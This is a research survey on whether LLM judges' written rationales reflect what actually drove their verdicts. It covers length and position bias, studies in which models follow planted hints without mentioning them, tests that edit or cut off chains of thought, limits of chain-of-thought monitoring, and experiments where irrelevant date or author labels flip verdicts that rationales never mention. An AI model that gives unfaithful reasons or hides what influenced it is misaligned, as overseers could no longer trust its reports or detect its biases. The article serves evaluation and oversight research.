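# Unfaithful rationales in AI judges: when the stated reasons are not what drove the verdict

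## What a judge's rationale is and what would make it faithful

Companies that build language models use other language models to grade them. A model that does this grading is called a judge, and researchers call the practice "LLM-as-a-judge". A judge reads one or more answers, writes a rationale that gives reasons, and ends with a verdict, which is a choice or a score. A rationale is faithful when it states the factors that produced the verdict. If an answer won because it was long but the rationale gives accuracy as the reason, the rationale is unfaithful, even if it sounds sensible.

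### From two answers to a training signal

Judges often compare two answers to the same question. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, write the prompt as P = (I, Q, R₁, R₂), where I is the instructions, Q is the question, and R₁ and R₂ are the two answers. The verdict is the preference the model outputs given P.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) includes the full instructions given to the judge. The judge had to weigh helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and disregard the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants. It had to write a short explanation first and then print one letter in a fixed format, with A or B for the better answer and C for a tie.

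A program extracts the letter but not the explanation. To rank models, the program counts wins. To train a model, developers store the question with the winning and losing answers in a preference dataset, then train a second model, the preference model, to predict which answers win. Its scores serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, which trains the first model to give higher-scoring answers.

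A generative reward model is a judge whose verdict serves directly as the reward, with no dataset in between. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes one that reasons through the strengths and weaknesses of two answers, rates each for helpfulness from 1 to 5, and then ranks the pair on a scale from 1 (the first is far better) to 6 (the second is far better). *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) runs a judge of this kind on every pair of answers that the model in training produces for a prompt, then adjusts the rewards to favour concise answers. Because that adjustment comes after the judge has finished, even a perfectly faithful rationale would not account for the whole reward.

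### Why judges write reasons

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, made an early case for written reasons. The researchers wanted to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm, so they wrote sixteen short principles instead. A model produced two responses to each prompt, a "feedback model" picked the better one according to a principle, and a preference model learned from the picks. In the basic version, the feedback model wrote no reasons. Its prompt ended with "The answer is:", and the researchers used the probabilities of "(A)" and "(B)" as training targets. In the other version, they prompted it with "Let's think step-by-step", and it wrote a chain of thought, or step-by-step text, before the answer.

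The reasoning made larger models markedly more accurate on 438 test comparisons. Bai and colleagues also presented it as a gain in transparency, a way to "make AI decision making explicit during training".

Two observations in the same paper give reason to doubt that hope. First, the chain of thought usually named a winner, and the model then gave that option a probability close to 1. The researchers had to clamp these probabilities to between 40 and 60 percent to keep the trained assistant from drifting towards extreme responses. The written reasoning therefore determined the verdict, but this doesn't show what led the model to write that reasoning. Second, in an earlier training stage, a model criticised its own harmful answer and then rewrote it. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, yet the rewritten answers were generally less harmful, and for large models skipping the critique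 made no noticeable difference. Bai and colleagues kept the critiques partly for the transparency they might provide, but an inaccurate critique that the revision hardly needs is weak evidence of how the model reached the revision.

The claim that AI judges are transparent has persisted. Zheng and colleagues name explainability and scalability as the two key benefits of judges. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025) describes a judge that fills in a rubric and an evaluation before it answers, and claims that this makes the judge more interpretable.

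Accuracy has proved a less dependable reason for having judges write rationales. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compares small judges that reason first with small judges that answer at once, measuring the quality of the models each kind helps to train. With off-the-shelf judges, reasoning first led to higher peak quality. With judges trained for the job, answering at once led to the higher peak, 961 against 803 on a chess-style Elo scale. Where reasoning first doesn't produce a better reward, the case for it depends on transparency, and therefore on whether the stated reasons are what drove the verdict.

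### Three biases

Much of the evidence on this question concerns three known faults in judges.

- **Position bias** is a tendency to favour an answer because of its place in the prompt. A tester swaps the two answers and checks whether the same one still wins.
- **Length bias**, also called verbosity bias, is a tendency to favour longer answers beyond what their content merits.
- **Self-preference**, also called self-enhancement bias, is a tendency to favour the judge's own outputs, or those of its model family, beyond their merit. Merit is the difficulty here: Zheng and colleagues saw GPT-4 favour its own answers more than human judges did, but could not establish that this was bias.

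All three biases persist, and *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) reports them in judges that read images as well as text. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that length bias differs between model families, so a correction tuned to one provider's judge may not work on another's.

To test for length bias, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase the list without adding information, and put the rephrased items in front of the originals. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version in 91.3% of cases, while GPT-4 did so in 8.7%. GPT-3.5 picked one padded answer, on the central dogma of molecular biology, as "more detailed and accurate", although it defined transcription and translation twice each.

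### Five properties that are easy to confuse

In an invented case of the same sort, someone asks how to keep basil fresh. Answer A says in three sentences to trim the stems, stand them in water, and leave the glass at room temperature. Answer B gives the same advice, adds that a loose plastic bag over the leaves helps a little, and then restates everything until it is four times as long as A. A panel of cooks prefers A because the bag hardly matters and the rest of what B adds is padding. The judge picks B and writes that both answers are accurate but B is "more thorough".

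The verdict is incorrect if the cooks' preference is the reference label. The rationale still fits the verdict, since both favor B. That kind of fit is a minimal requirement, but people don't always meet it. *Judge AI* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Spamann and Klöhn in which three human judges voted to reverse a conviction but gave reasons that supported affirming it.

The rationale is also plausible, meaning that it would convince a reader. A fluent model can easily write plausible rationales. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 compared two answers about business etiquette in Japan in both orders. Each time, it called the first answer "more detailed" and listed topics to support this. Either rationale would seem convincing if read alone. The same researchers showed GPT-4's judgments to people who had chosen differently, who called the judgments reasonable in 75% of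 cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. These figures measure how persuasive the judgments were and don't show what caused them.

One test of a rationale is whether it matches the reasons people would give. The rationale in the basil case fails this test, but a judge can fail it even when its verdict is correct. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, describe a request for advertisements for a product named "Tips", with a limit of 100 characters. Two OpenAI models, o3 and the smaller o3-mini, chose the same answer as the human expert. The reasons o3 gave matched three of the expert's four, including that the losing answer broke the limit and left out the product's name. The reasons o3-mini gave matched none of them. It praised emoji and a heading with the words "Under 100 Characters", but did not check the count.

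*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that models often give the correct preference label with a flawed critique, but in mathematics they rarely reach a correct answer through invalid steps. The paper attributes this difference to the number of possible answers. A preference label has only two, so a random guess is right half the time, while a mathematics problem has many.

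None of this settles whether a rationale is faithful. The emoji and the heading may really have driven o3-mini's verdict, even though they were poor reasons, and o3 may have listed the reasons an expert would give but decided for different ones. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) drew a distinction that later work relies on, between plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to humans, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. The paper concluded that tests of faithfulness should use neither human ratings of the explanation nor human-provided correct answers. People who could see whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

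Jacovi and Goldberg also showed that an explanation can be useful without being faithful. In their example, a system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with the highlights than without them, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decides. Jacovi and Goldberg thought a plausible but unfaithful explanation might be the worst case for a court that relies on a model's prediction of reoffending.

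Researchers use the word "faithful" in different ways. Mittal and Arike (2026), in *C²-Faith*, count reasoning as faithful when each step follows from the earlier ones and no essential step is missing. A proof could meet that standard and still not be how the model got its answer. Researchers have to use indirect tests for faithfulness in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, because they cannot observe the model's decision process directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the conclusions of these tests can differ between tasks and models, and calls validating the tests an open problem.

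### Three causal patterns

Whether "more thorough" is faithful in the basil case depends on how the judge reached its verdict, and three different processes could have produced that same sentence.

In one case, the reasons produce the verdict. The judge goes through the points in each answer, finds that only B mentions the plastic bag, writes "more thorough" for that reason, and picks B because of what it wrote. The padding doesn't affect the verdict. The cooks would still call the verdict wrong, but the rationale is faithful because it gives the reason the judge picked B.

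In another, B's length determined the verdict before the judge wrote anything. The judge then only had to find a presentable reason, and "more thorough" was an obvious choice. This is post-hoc justification, which means giving reasons to support a verdict already reached on other grounds. A rationale written after the verdict can still be true, as it would have been if the judge had settled early on B because of the plastic bag and then cited the bag.

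The third history is the easiest to miss. B's length biases the rationale rather than fixing the verdict in advance. The judge looks for what B adds without checking whether B repeats itself, so it counts each restatement as further coverage and concludes that B is more thorough. It picks B because of this rationale, and a different rationale would have led to a different verdict. The rationale therefore determines the verdict, but it never mentions the length that biased it.

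Two interventions would tell these histories apart. A tester could cut the plastic bag from B while keeping B just as long, or could leave both answers alone and make the judge give its verdict after a substituted rationale that favours A. Real judges would show shifts in percentages over many runs, but the expected directions are these:

| What happened in the judge | Cut the tip, keep the length | Substitute a rationale for A |
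|---|---|---|
| The tip produced the reasons, and the reasons the verdict | B loses its advantage | Verdict moves to A |
| Length settled the verdict, and the reasons came after | B still wins | B still wins |
| Length steered the reasons, and the reasons produced the verdict | B still wins | Verdict moves to A |

Substituting the rationale cannot by itself distinguish the top row from the bottom one. Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, ran this type of test on ordinary reasoning problems by replacing a model's written steps with random ones. GPT-4's accuracy at multiplication fell from 0.816 to 0.040, so its answers there depended on the steps. Its accuracy at addition barely changed, from 0.998 to 0.994, but fell to 0.826 when they put a wrong answer in the prompt. They class the addition steps as an explanation of a belief the model already held.

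Fu and colleagues go too far in equating the multiplication pattern, where the steps cause the answer and the prompt has no separate effect, with faithful reasoning. They define the prompt's separate effect with the written steps held constant, so they would miss a misleading suggestion that worked entirely by changing the steps.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, looked for this and called it "nudged reasoning". They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and selected 40 questions on which the hint worked. For each, they took a chain of thought that ended on the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then gave the model the same question without the hint, followed by longer and longer portions of this text, and let it finish 100 times from each point. The more of the text it had,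 the more often it ended on the hinted answer. The rise was usually gradual, and no single sentence accounted for it. The models also wrote "Wait", a common sign of second thoughts, 30% less often when they were given the hint.

Their other experiment is closer to judging. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, decided whether to invite a job candidate to interview. The researchers kept the résumé constant and changed the name to suggest either a Black woman or a White man. Averaged over eight prompts, 77.5% of the name's effect on the decision came through the kinds of sentences that appeared in the reasoning. The researchers estimated this figure statistically, not by editing the text, and the effect was significant for five of the eight résumés. Remarks that the candidate was overqualified were among the sentences that most often led to a rejection. A reader of such a remark learns a reason that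 moved the decision, but not whether the name made that reason more likely to come up.

The patterns can also mix within one judge. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, measured how much of a hint's effect bypasses the written reasoning and how much passes through it. Carried over to the basil case, with r₀ for the rationale the judge writes when B is unpadded and r₁ for the one it writes when B is padded, their two quantities are:

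- direct effect = p(B wins | padded, r₀) − p(B wins | unpadded, r₀)
- indirect effect = p(B wins | unpadded, r₁) − p(B wins | unpadded, r₀)

Suppose B wins 40% of the time when it is unpadded and the judge is given r₀. If padding B while keeping r₀ raises this to 45%, the direct effect is 5 points. If replacing r₀ with r₁ while leaving B unpadded raises the win rate from 40% to 80%, the indirect effect is 40 points, and nearly all the influence of length goes through the reasons. A large direct effect would point to post-hoc justification. In Zaman and Srivastava's experiments, the two effects were often similar in size when the hint was a professor's opinion. The direct effect generally dominated when metadata in the prompt revealed the answer, and the indirect effect dominated when the only hint was a pattern of black squares beside the answer options.

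They argue from this that silence about a hint does not prove a rationale unfaithful. Any prose account leaves out much of the computation behind it, so it may just be incomplete. Jacovi and Goldberg had similarly asked researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since every explanation loses information. The objection is fair against a test that looks only for a mention of the hint, but it is a weaker defense of the basil rationale. If length changed the verdict from A to B, leaving it out misleads anyone who wants to know whether the judge rewards padding, even though "more thorough" is a true report of the last step.

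## Earlier experiments on unfaithful chain-of-thought reasoning

Before researchers ran these tests on AI judges, they ran similar ones on models answering exam questions. Exam questions have known correct answers, which makes outside influence easier to spot. If a model switches from the correct option to a wrong one that a tester has just suggested, the suggestion is the likely cause. The tester can then check whether the model's chain of thought mentions the suggestion.

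### Planted cues

Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models several solved multiple-choice questions to imitate, all with "(A)" as the correct option. The models then wrote reasoning to justify "(A)" on a new question without mentioning the pattern, according to *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024). Researchers call a detail like this, which should not affect the answer, a cue.

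Chua and colleagues extended the design to nine biases and tested GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023. They measured how much more often the model chose a particular wrong option when the prompt pointed to it. In one version, a black square marked the correct option in each solved example and a wrong option in the real question. The model chose the wrong option 52 percentage points more often with the square, and 23 points more often when a user suggested it. The researchers also read 1,040 biased responses from GPT-3.5 and two further-trained versions of it. For most of the biases, no response mentioned the cue, and GPT-3.5 mentioned a user's suggestion only 4% of the time.

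Some of these cases would have passed a check of their logic. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions from 57 subjects, 27.2% of GPT-3.5's responses contained biased reasoning that was logically valid and supported the answer.

Those figures predate reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, compared three reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts. They counted a cue as acknowledged only if the response described its effect on the choice, not if it merely repeated the cue. When the cue was a Stanford professor's opinion, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged it in 59% of the cases where it changed the answer. DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model built on the same base, did so in 7%.

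The advantage depended on the cue. R1 acknowledged the black squares 25% of the time. When the testers inserted a wrong answer into the model's own side of the conversation and asked it to reconsider, R1 acknowledged that answer only 6% of the time. When a user objected and asked "Are you sure?", every model changed its answer and almost never acknowledged the objection.

Chua and Evans suspected that training explained the gap. R1 had learned mainly from rewards for correct final answers, while developers had usually trained ordinary models with reward models that scored the whole response. To test this, they had GPT-4o score pairs of responses that had both followed the same cue. It strongly preferred responses that didn't mention the cue. In one pair, the response that admitted deferring to the professor received 0, and the one that made up a historical justification received 9. Chua and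 Evans call this indirect evidence because they had no access to the reward models that developers had used. The result does show that a judge can penalise a response for honestly stating a bad reason.

Chen and colleagues (2025) placed six kinds of hint in questions from MMLU and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. According to Young (2026), who repeated the design in *Lie to Me*, they found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that changed its answer 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

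Young tested 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights on 498 questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong option for that question. The acknowledgement rate (the share of influenced responses that named the hint as a reason) ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of the difference.

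How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on the kind of hint. They acknowledged a leaked answer key 79.4% of the time and a professor's opinion 53.9% of the time. The rate was lowest, at 35.5%, when the hint was a claim that the model had chosen the same option in an earlier conversation.

These percentages are only rough estimates because they vary between studies and graders. Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, nearly double the figure from Chen and colleagues. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model, and a looser standard for acknowledgement. The grader also made a large difference. For the professor hint, Claude Sonnet 4 found an acknowledgement in 53.9% of cases, while a keyword search backed by a panel of three other models found one in 97.3%.

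A rougher keyword count compared the models' reasoning with the answers they showed to the user. On average, about 87.5% of influenced responses mentioned the hint in the reasoning and 28.6% in the answer. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young describes this as systematic suppression, which is a stronger claim than the counts support, since a short final answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. Still, anyone who saved only the final answers would lose most of the acknowledgements of the hint.

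### Editing the reasoning

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether the reasoning affects the answer at all, whereas experiments with planted cues test what the reasoning leaves out. They sampled 100 chains of thought from a 175-billion-parameter model for each question in eight multiple-choice sets, then edited the chains in four ways.

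- **Truncation.** They cut the chain after each sentence and asked for the answer. If the answer already matched the one from the full chain, the remaining sentences were probably post-hoc justification.
- **Added mistakes.** They had another model insert an error into one sentence, then let the original model continue from there. If the answer stayed the same, the model was probably ignoring what it had written.
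- **Paraphrasing.** They reworded the start of the chain and let the model continue. A fall in accuracy would have suggested that the exact wording carried information hidden from human readers.
- **Filler.** They replaced the chain with rows of dots. A rise in accuracy over no reasoning would have suggested that the model was using the extra computing time for work it did not write down.

Paraphrasing barely changed accuracy and filler did not improve it, so there was no sign that the model hid information in its wording or did reasoning it didn't write down. The effects of truncation and added mistakes varied widely between sets of questions. To measure the effect of each edit, Lanham and colleagues plotted how often the answer matched the original against how much of the chain came before the cut or mistake, then calculated the area above the curve. A score of 0 means the edit never changed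 the answer, and a higher score means the answer depended more on the chain.

| Questions | Truncation score | Added-mistakes score | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems (AQuA) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| Logic problems (LogiQA) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

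The model could answer the school science questions without reasoning first, and its reasoning rarely changed its answers. On the logic problems, reasoning improved accuracy by only one percentage point, yet the answers depended heavily on it. An AI judge may therefore follow its rationale even when the rationale doesn't make its verdicts more accurate.

Lanham and colleagues did not treat a high score as proof of faithfulness. Truncation, like the substitution test in the basil example, could show that a judge had chosen its verdict in advance, but not that length had biased the rationale.

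Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes. On seven of the eight question sets, reasoning changed the answers of a model with 13 billion parameters more often than those of one with 175 billion. They suggested that more capable models rely less on the written reasoning because they can often answer without it.

Bentham, Stringham and Marasović, in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, found a flaw in this comparison. Some small models tend to pick the same letter whatever the order of the options, so they give the same answer with and without reasoning, which makes the reasoning look post-hoc. After correcting for this, they found that the smallest models no longer looked less faithful than mid-sized ones and that the unfaithfulness score correlated with accuracy. The measure may therefore partly reflect how capable a model is. A judge that favours whichever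 answer comes first would cause the same problem, since the order of the answers alone could keep its verdict the same when the rationale is truncated.

### Reversed questions

Both designs involve altering the prompt or the reasoning. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful reasoning without altering either. They asked models "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?" A model that answers Yes to both, or No to both, has contradicted itself.

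In one pair of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash had to say whether the Ajay River in India lies south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and correctly answered No. When the question was reversed, it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents, and answered No again. Over 200 attempts at each question, it answered No 198 times to the first and 126 times to the second. Either argument might seem plausible on its own, but the model applied the hemisphere rule only when it led to No.

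The full experiment used 4,834 pairs and ten responses to each question. A pair counted as unfaithful only if it met three conditions:

1. Accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
2. Across all questions of the same type, such as which of two books is shorter, the model's answers leaned towards Yes or No by at least 5 points.
3. The question with the lower accuracy was the one whose correct answer went against that lean.

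By this standard, GPT-4o-mini was unfaithful on 13.49% of pairs, Claude 3.5 Haiku on 7.42% and DeepSeek-R1 on 0.37%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, allowed to reason for up to 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words), was unfaithful on two pairs, or 0.04%.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet is also the model that left hints unmentioned 75% of the time in the experiment by Chen and colleagues. The two figures are compatible, because they are shares of different things. A hint experiment discards every response that the hint did not change, then asks how many of the rest are silent. Arcuschin and colleagues counted all pairs, including the great majority in which nothing went wrong. Young's data can show how much this matters. The five hints that Young graded for acknowledgement produced 29,880 responses, of which 10,276 switched to the hinted option and 3,115 did so without acknowledging the hint:

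- silent share of influenced responses = 3,115 / 10,276 ≈ 30%
- silent share of all hinted responses = 3,115 / 29,880 ≈ 10%

The remaining difference has several likely causes. Testers choose hints because they change answers, while a model's ordinary leaning towards Yes or No may be weak. The criteria for an unfaithful pair are also strict, so a leaning that lowers accuracy from 90% to 60% does not count. Reasonable changes to the thresholds moved the rates by only a few points, though that is a lot for a model with a rate near zero. Removing ambiguous questions lowered the range of rates across models from 3.2–19.6% to 0.04–13.5%.

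Claude's low rate of unfaithful pairs also came partly from declining to answer. With the 1,024-token limit, it answered "unknown" at least once on 27.1% of the questions. With a 64,000-token limit, that share fell to 6.5%, and the number of unfaithful pairs rose slightly, partly because the model invented reasons to answer Yes or No.

Contradictory answers do not prove that a model chose first and justified its choice afterwards. As Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge, different wording might lead it to recall different facts, such as another release date for a film, and base its answer on them. But in a median of 18% of unfaithful pairs, the model used the same facts both times and changed only the argument, as Gemini did with the river, so different recall cannot explain those cases.

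### When reasoning is still informative

Several researchers think that hint experiments make reasoning look less useful than it is. Zaman and Srivastava applied other tests to chains of thought in which a model had followed a hint without mentioning it. In one test, they trained the model to forget individual reasoning steps and checked whether its answer changed. For Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, at least half of the chains they could test contained a step that affected the answer.

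Zaman and Srivastava also sampled each response 128 times, kept the samples that followed the hint, and estimated the chance that at least one of k would mention it. If n samples followed the hint and c of those mentioned it, the chance is 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n. With the professor hint, the chance for Google's Gemma-3-4B rose to nearly 90% at k = 16. They take the rise as a sign that much of the failure to mention hints is incompleteness. Extra samples made little difference when the hint was black squares or an answer hidden in metadata.

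The measure is lenient, though. If 13 of 128 samples mention a hint, someone who reads one rationale per verdict has a 10% chance of seeing it mentioned, while a group of sixteen samples has an 84% chance of including at least one mention. Any hint that a model mentions occasionally will show a similarly steep rise, whatever the reason the model usually leaves it out.

*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), by the evaluation organisation METR, examines whether a model's reasoning contains enough information for developers to monitor the model, and its experiments suggest that it might. METR treats the chain of thought as a scratchpad for tasks that need planning or memory. On this view, the text should be most informative when the model cannot do the task without writing things down.

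Emmons and colleagues found support for this idea in Google's Gemini models, and Dhoot and Hao (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, repeated the experiment on 11 recent models from six developers. They used science questions that each model could usually answer correctly. A simple hint stated a wrong answer outright, while a complex hint required arithmetic to find the hinted answer. For example, a complex hint might give the answer as the letter numbered (X + D) mod 4, where A = 0, B = 1 and so on. If X is 23 and D is 3, the sum is 26, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, so the hinted answer is C.

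When a simple hint pointed to a wrong option, every model chose that option without mentioning the hint more often than it chose the same option when given no hint. The increase ranged from 3 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B to 38 for GPT-5.5, so the problem persists in newer models. For complex hints, the largest increase was 5 points, and models that followed such a hint generally wrote out the calculation.

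This only partly supports the scratchpad view. As Dhoot and Hao point out, the models may have failed to work out the complex hints, or may have been less willing to follow them. In a further experiment, some models could work out a hint without writing anything, but they usually showed their work. The rate of following a hint without showing the work stayed below 30% for every combination of model and task. The task does not require these models to show their work, and different training could remove the habit.

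Many verdicts do not require written reasoning either. In the experiments on generative reward models described earlier, small judges trained for the task led to better results when they answered immediately. When a judge can choose between two answers without writing out its reasoning, the difficulty of the task gives little assurance that its rationale will reveal an improper influence.

### From exam questions to preferences

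These designs transfer fairly directly to judging. A misleading label on an answer can replace the professor's opinion, a tester can cut off a rationale partway through, and swapping two answers resembles reversing a question. In an early version of the swap, Chua and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to choose between responses written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and it changed its choice in 51% of cases when they reversed the order. They then trained it to reason the same way with and without a user's suggested answer. The training reduced the effect of such suggestions by 86%, but the model still changed its choice in 49% of cases when the order was reversed, so training against one cue may not reduce the effect of another.

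Results are harder to interpret when the questions are about preferences, which often have no correct answer. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, when they tested 15 recent models on matters of opinion. One scenario concerned a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The prompt also revealed the user's leanings, such as liberal or conservative, either in a plain summary or through raw material such as emails and browsing history. This information appeared in the user's message or in the output of a software tool.

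To meet the researchers' standard, the reasoning had to record a decision to tailor the answer to the user's views, not just mention them. All 15 models recorded this decision less often when they had to infer the views from raw material, and also when the information came from a tool. Among all cases with a cue, the share of answers that followed the user's views without a record of the decision was 3 to 21 percentage points higher with tool output. Telling the models to name the source of every relevant piece of information narrowed this gap in seven models and widened it in four.

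In some of the silent cases, the user's preference may not have influenced the model. Each scenario appeared once with each of two opposing preferences, so a model that ignored the user and always took the same side would match one of them. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by counting a case only if the model had stayed uncommitted without the cue. But a model could still happen to take a side on the second attempt, and these coincidences would make up a larger share of the matches when cues are weak.

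Chua and Evans found that models answering exam questions switched answers about 1% to 5% of the time for reasons unrelated to the cue, such as randomness or small changes in wording. An AI judge could switch much more often for such reasons when comparing two answers of nearly equal quality, so a tester needs to know how often its verdict changes when nothing relevant has changed.

A judge's stated reasons are also harder to check. When a model gives contradictory answers to a pair of factual questions, at least one answer is wrong, and the reasoning behind it often contains a false date or a bad inference. Arcuschin and colleagues warn that subjective questions may have several valid arguments on each side. A judge that prefers the padded basil answer because of its length can cite the plastic bag, a small but real advantage, and no answer key will show that the bag had nothing to do with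 the verdict.

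## Irrelevant labels that change verdicts and go unmentioned

Testers can get around this problem by attaching a label to each answer, such as the year it was supposedly written, and then swapping the labels while leaving the answers unchanged. If the winner changes, they can attribute the change to the labels without knowing which answer is better. They can then check whether the rationale mentions the label, as researchers did with hints in exam questions.

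*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) ran this test on OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended it to six judges and six kinds of label. In both papers, some labels changed many verdicts, and most judges rarely or never mentioned them.

### How the experiments worked

Each paper used 100 pairs of texts from each of two collections. ELI5 contains answers from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", where people explain facts simply. LitBench contains short pieces of creative writing. Below each pair, the prompt included an invented sentence about each text, such as "Response 1 was written recently (in 2025)" and "Response 2 was written a long time ago (in 1950)".

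The 2025 paper used labels for the date and the source (human author, human expert, language model or unknown). The 2026 paper added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. The texts stayed in the same order when the labels were swapped, so position bias alone could not change the winner. The researchers also set the judges to always pick the most probable next word, which removes most of the randomness.

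Marioriyad and colleagues define the verdict shift rate as the share of verdicts that flip when the labels swap. The figure they report, however, is a difference between two win rates. For dates it is:

verdict shift = P(first text wins | first new, second old) − P(first text wins | first old, second new)

The acknowledgement rate is the share of rationales that mention the label, averaged over both ways of assigning the labels. The 2025 paper counts a mention only if the rationale gives the label as a reason, while the 2026 paper counts any explicit reference. Neither paper states who or what did the counting, which could matter a good deal because Young's rates depended heavily on the grader.

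### What a shift of 30 points means

GPT-4o compared 100 pairs of ELI5 answers. It chose the first answer in 72 pairs when that answer was labelled 2025 and the second was labelled 1950. When the labels were swapped, it chose the first answer in 42 pairs, a drop of 30 points. It did not mention a date in any of its 200 rationales. According to Marioriyad and colleagues, the judges instead cited qualities such as clarity, fluency and completeness.

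The 30 points are a net figure. Let b be the number of pairs in which the first answer wins only with the newer date, and c the number in which it wins only with the older date. Then:

- b − c = 72 − 42 = 30
- pairs that changed winner = b + c = 30 + 2c

Between 30 and 86 pairs changed winner. The number is 30 if the first answer never lost with the newer date a pair that it won without it. There can be at most 28 such pairs, because the first answer lost only 28 when it had the newer date, and if there were 28, the number of changed pairs would be 86.

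For measuring bias, a net figure has an advantage over a count of flips because changes unrelated to the dates should go in both directions and mostly cancel out. GPT-4o's result is unlikely to be due to chance. Even if 86 pairs changed, 58 in one direction and 28 in the other, a fair coin would produce a split that uneven only about 0.2% of the time.

Smaller shifts are much less reliable. When the stories were labeled with dates, Gemini-2.5-Flash picked the first story 77 times in one condition and 73 in the other. Ten pairs with changed verdicts, seven in one direction and three in the other, could produce that shift, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time.

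The same caution applies to the ranking of sources that Marioriyad and colleagues propose, with experts first, then human authors, language models and unknown sources. Some gaps are large. GPT-4o shifted by 18 points on ELI5 when the labels were "expert" and "unknown", and Gemini-2.5-Flash shifted by 22 points on LitBench when they were "human" and "language model". But many others are only 3 to 7 points, and the 2025 paper never compares "expert" directly with "human".

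That paper's results cover 3,400 rationales from 34 combinations of judge, collection and labels, and none of the rationales gave the label as a reason.

### Six judges and six kinds of label

The 2026 paper reports the same date shifts for GPT-4o as the 2025 paper, so its results for that judge are probably not an independent repeat. Its main contribution is the wider range of judges and labels. These are the date results for five of the judges:

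| Judge | Shift on ELI5 (points) | Rationales naming the date | Shift on LitBench (points) | Rationales naming the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | 0% | 16 | 0% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 13 | 0% | 9 | 1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37 | 0% | 14 | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 37 | 46% | 31 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 32 | 57% | 29 | 5% |

The sixth judge, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, had the largest shift on LitBench, 71 points towards the story with the newer date. It never mentioned a date in either collection.

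Only Gemma and Qwen often mentioned the date in their rationales, and only on ELI5. About half of their rationales there mentioned it, yet their verdicts shifted as much as those of the judges that never did. On LitBench their verdicts shifted almost as much, but their rationales hardly ever mentioned the date, possibly because a date is a more acceptable reason to doubt a factual answer than to dislike a story.

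Qwen favoured stories by "educated" authors by 74 points and named the label in 13% of its rationales for stories, compared with 76% on ELI5. Gemma favoured stories by "human" authors over those by "language models" by 45 points and named the source in 1.5% of its rationales. Judges tended to favour older authors, but none mentioned age in a rationale about a story. Gender had no consistent effect, with shifts between −6 and +4 points, and no judge mentioned it.

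Averaged over all judges and labels, verdicts shifted by about 18 points on ELI5 and 23 on LitBench, while the acknowledgement rate was 10% on ELI5 and 2% on LitBench. Marioriyad and colleagues suggest that acknowledgement is more common in models with downloadable weights than in commercial ones. That difference comes largely from Gemma and Qwen, since Llama's weights are also downloadable and the date never appeared in its rationales.

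### Mentioning a label without using it

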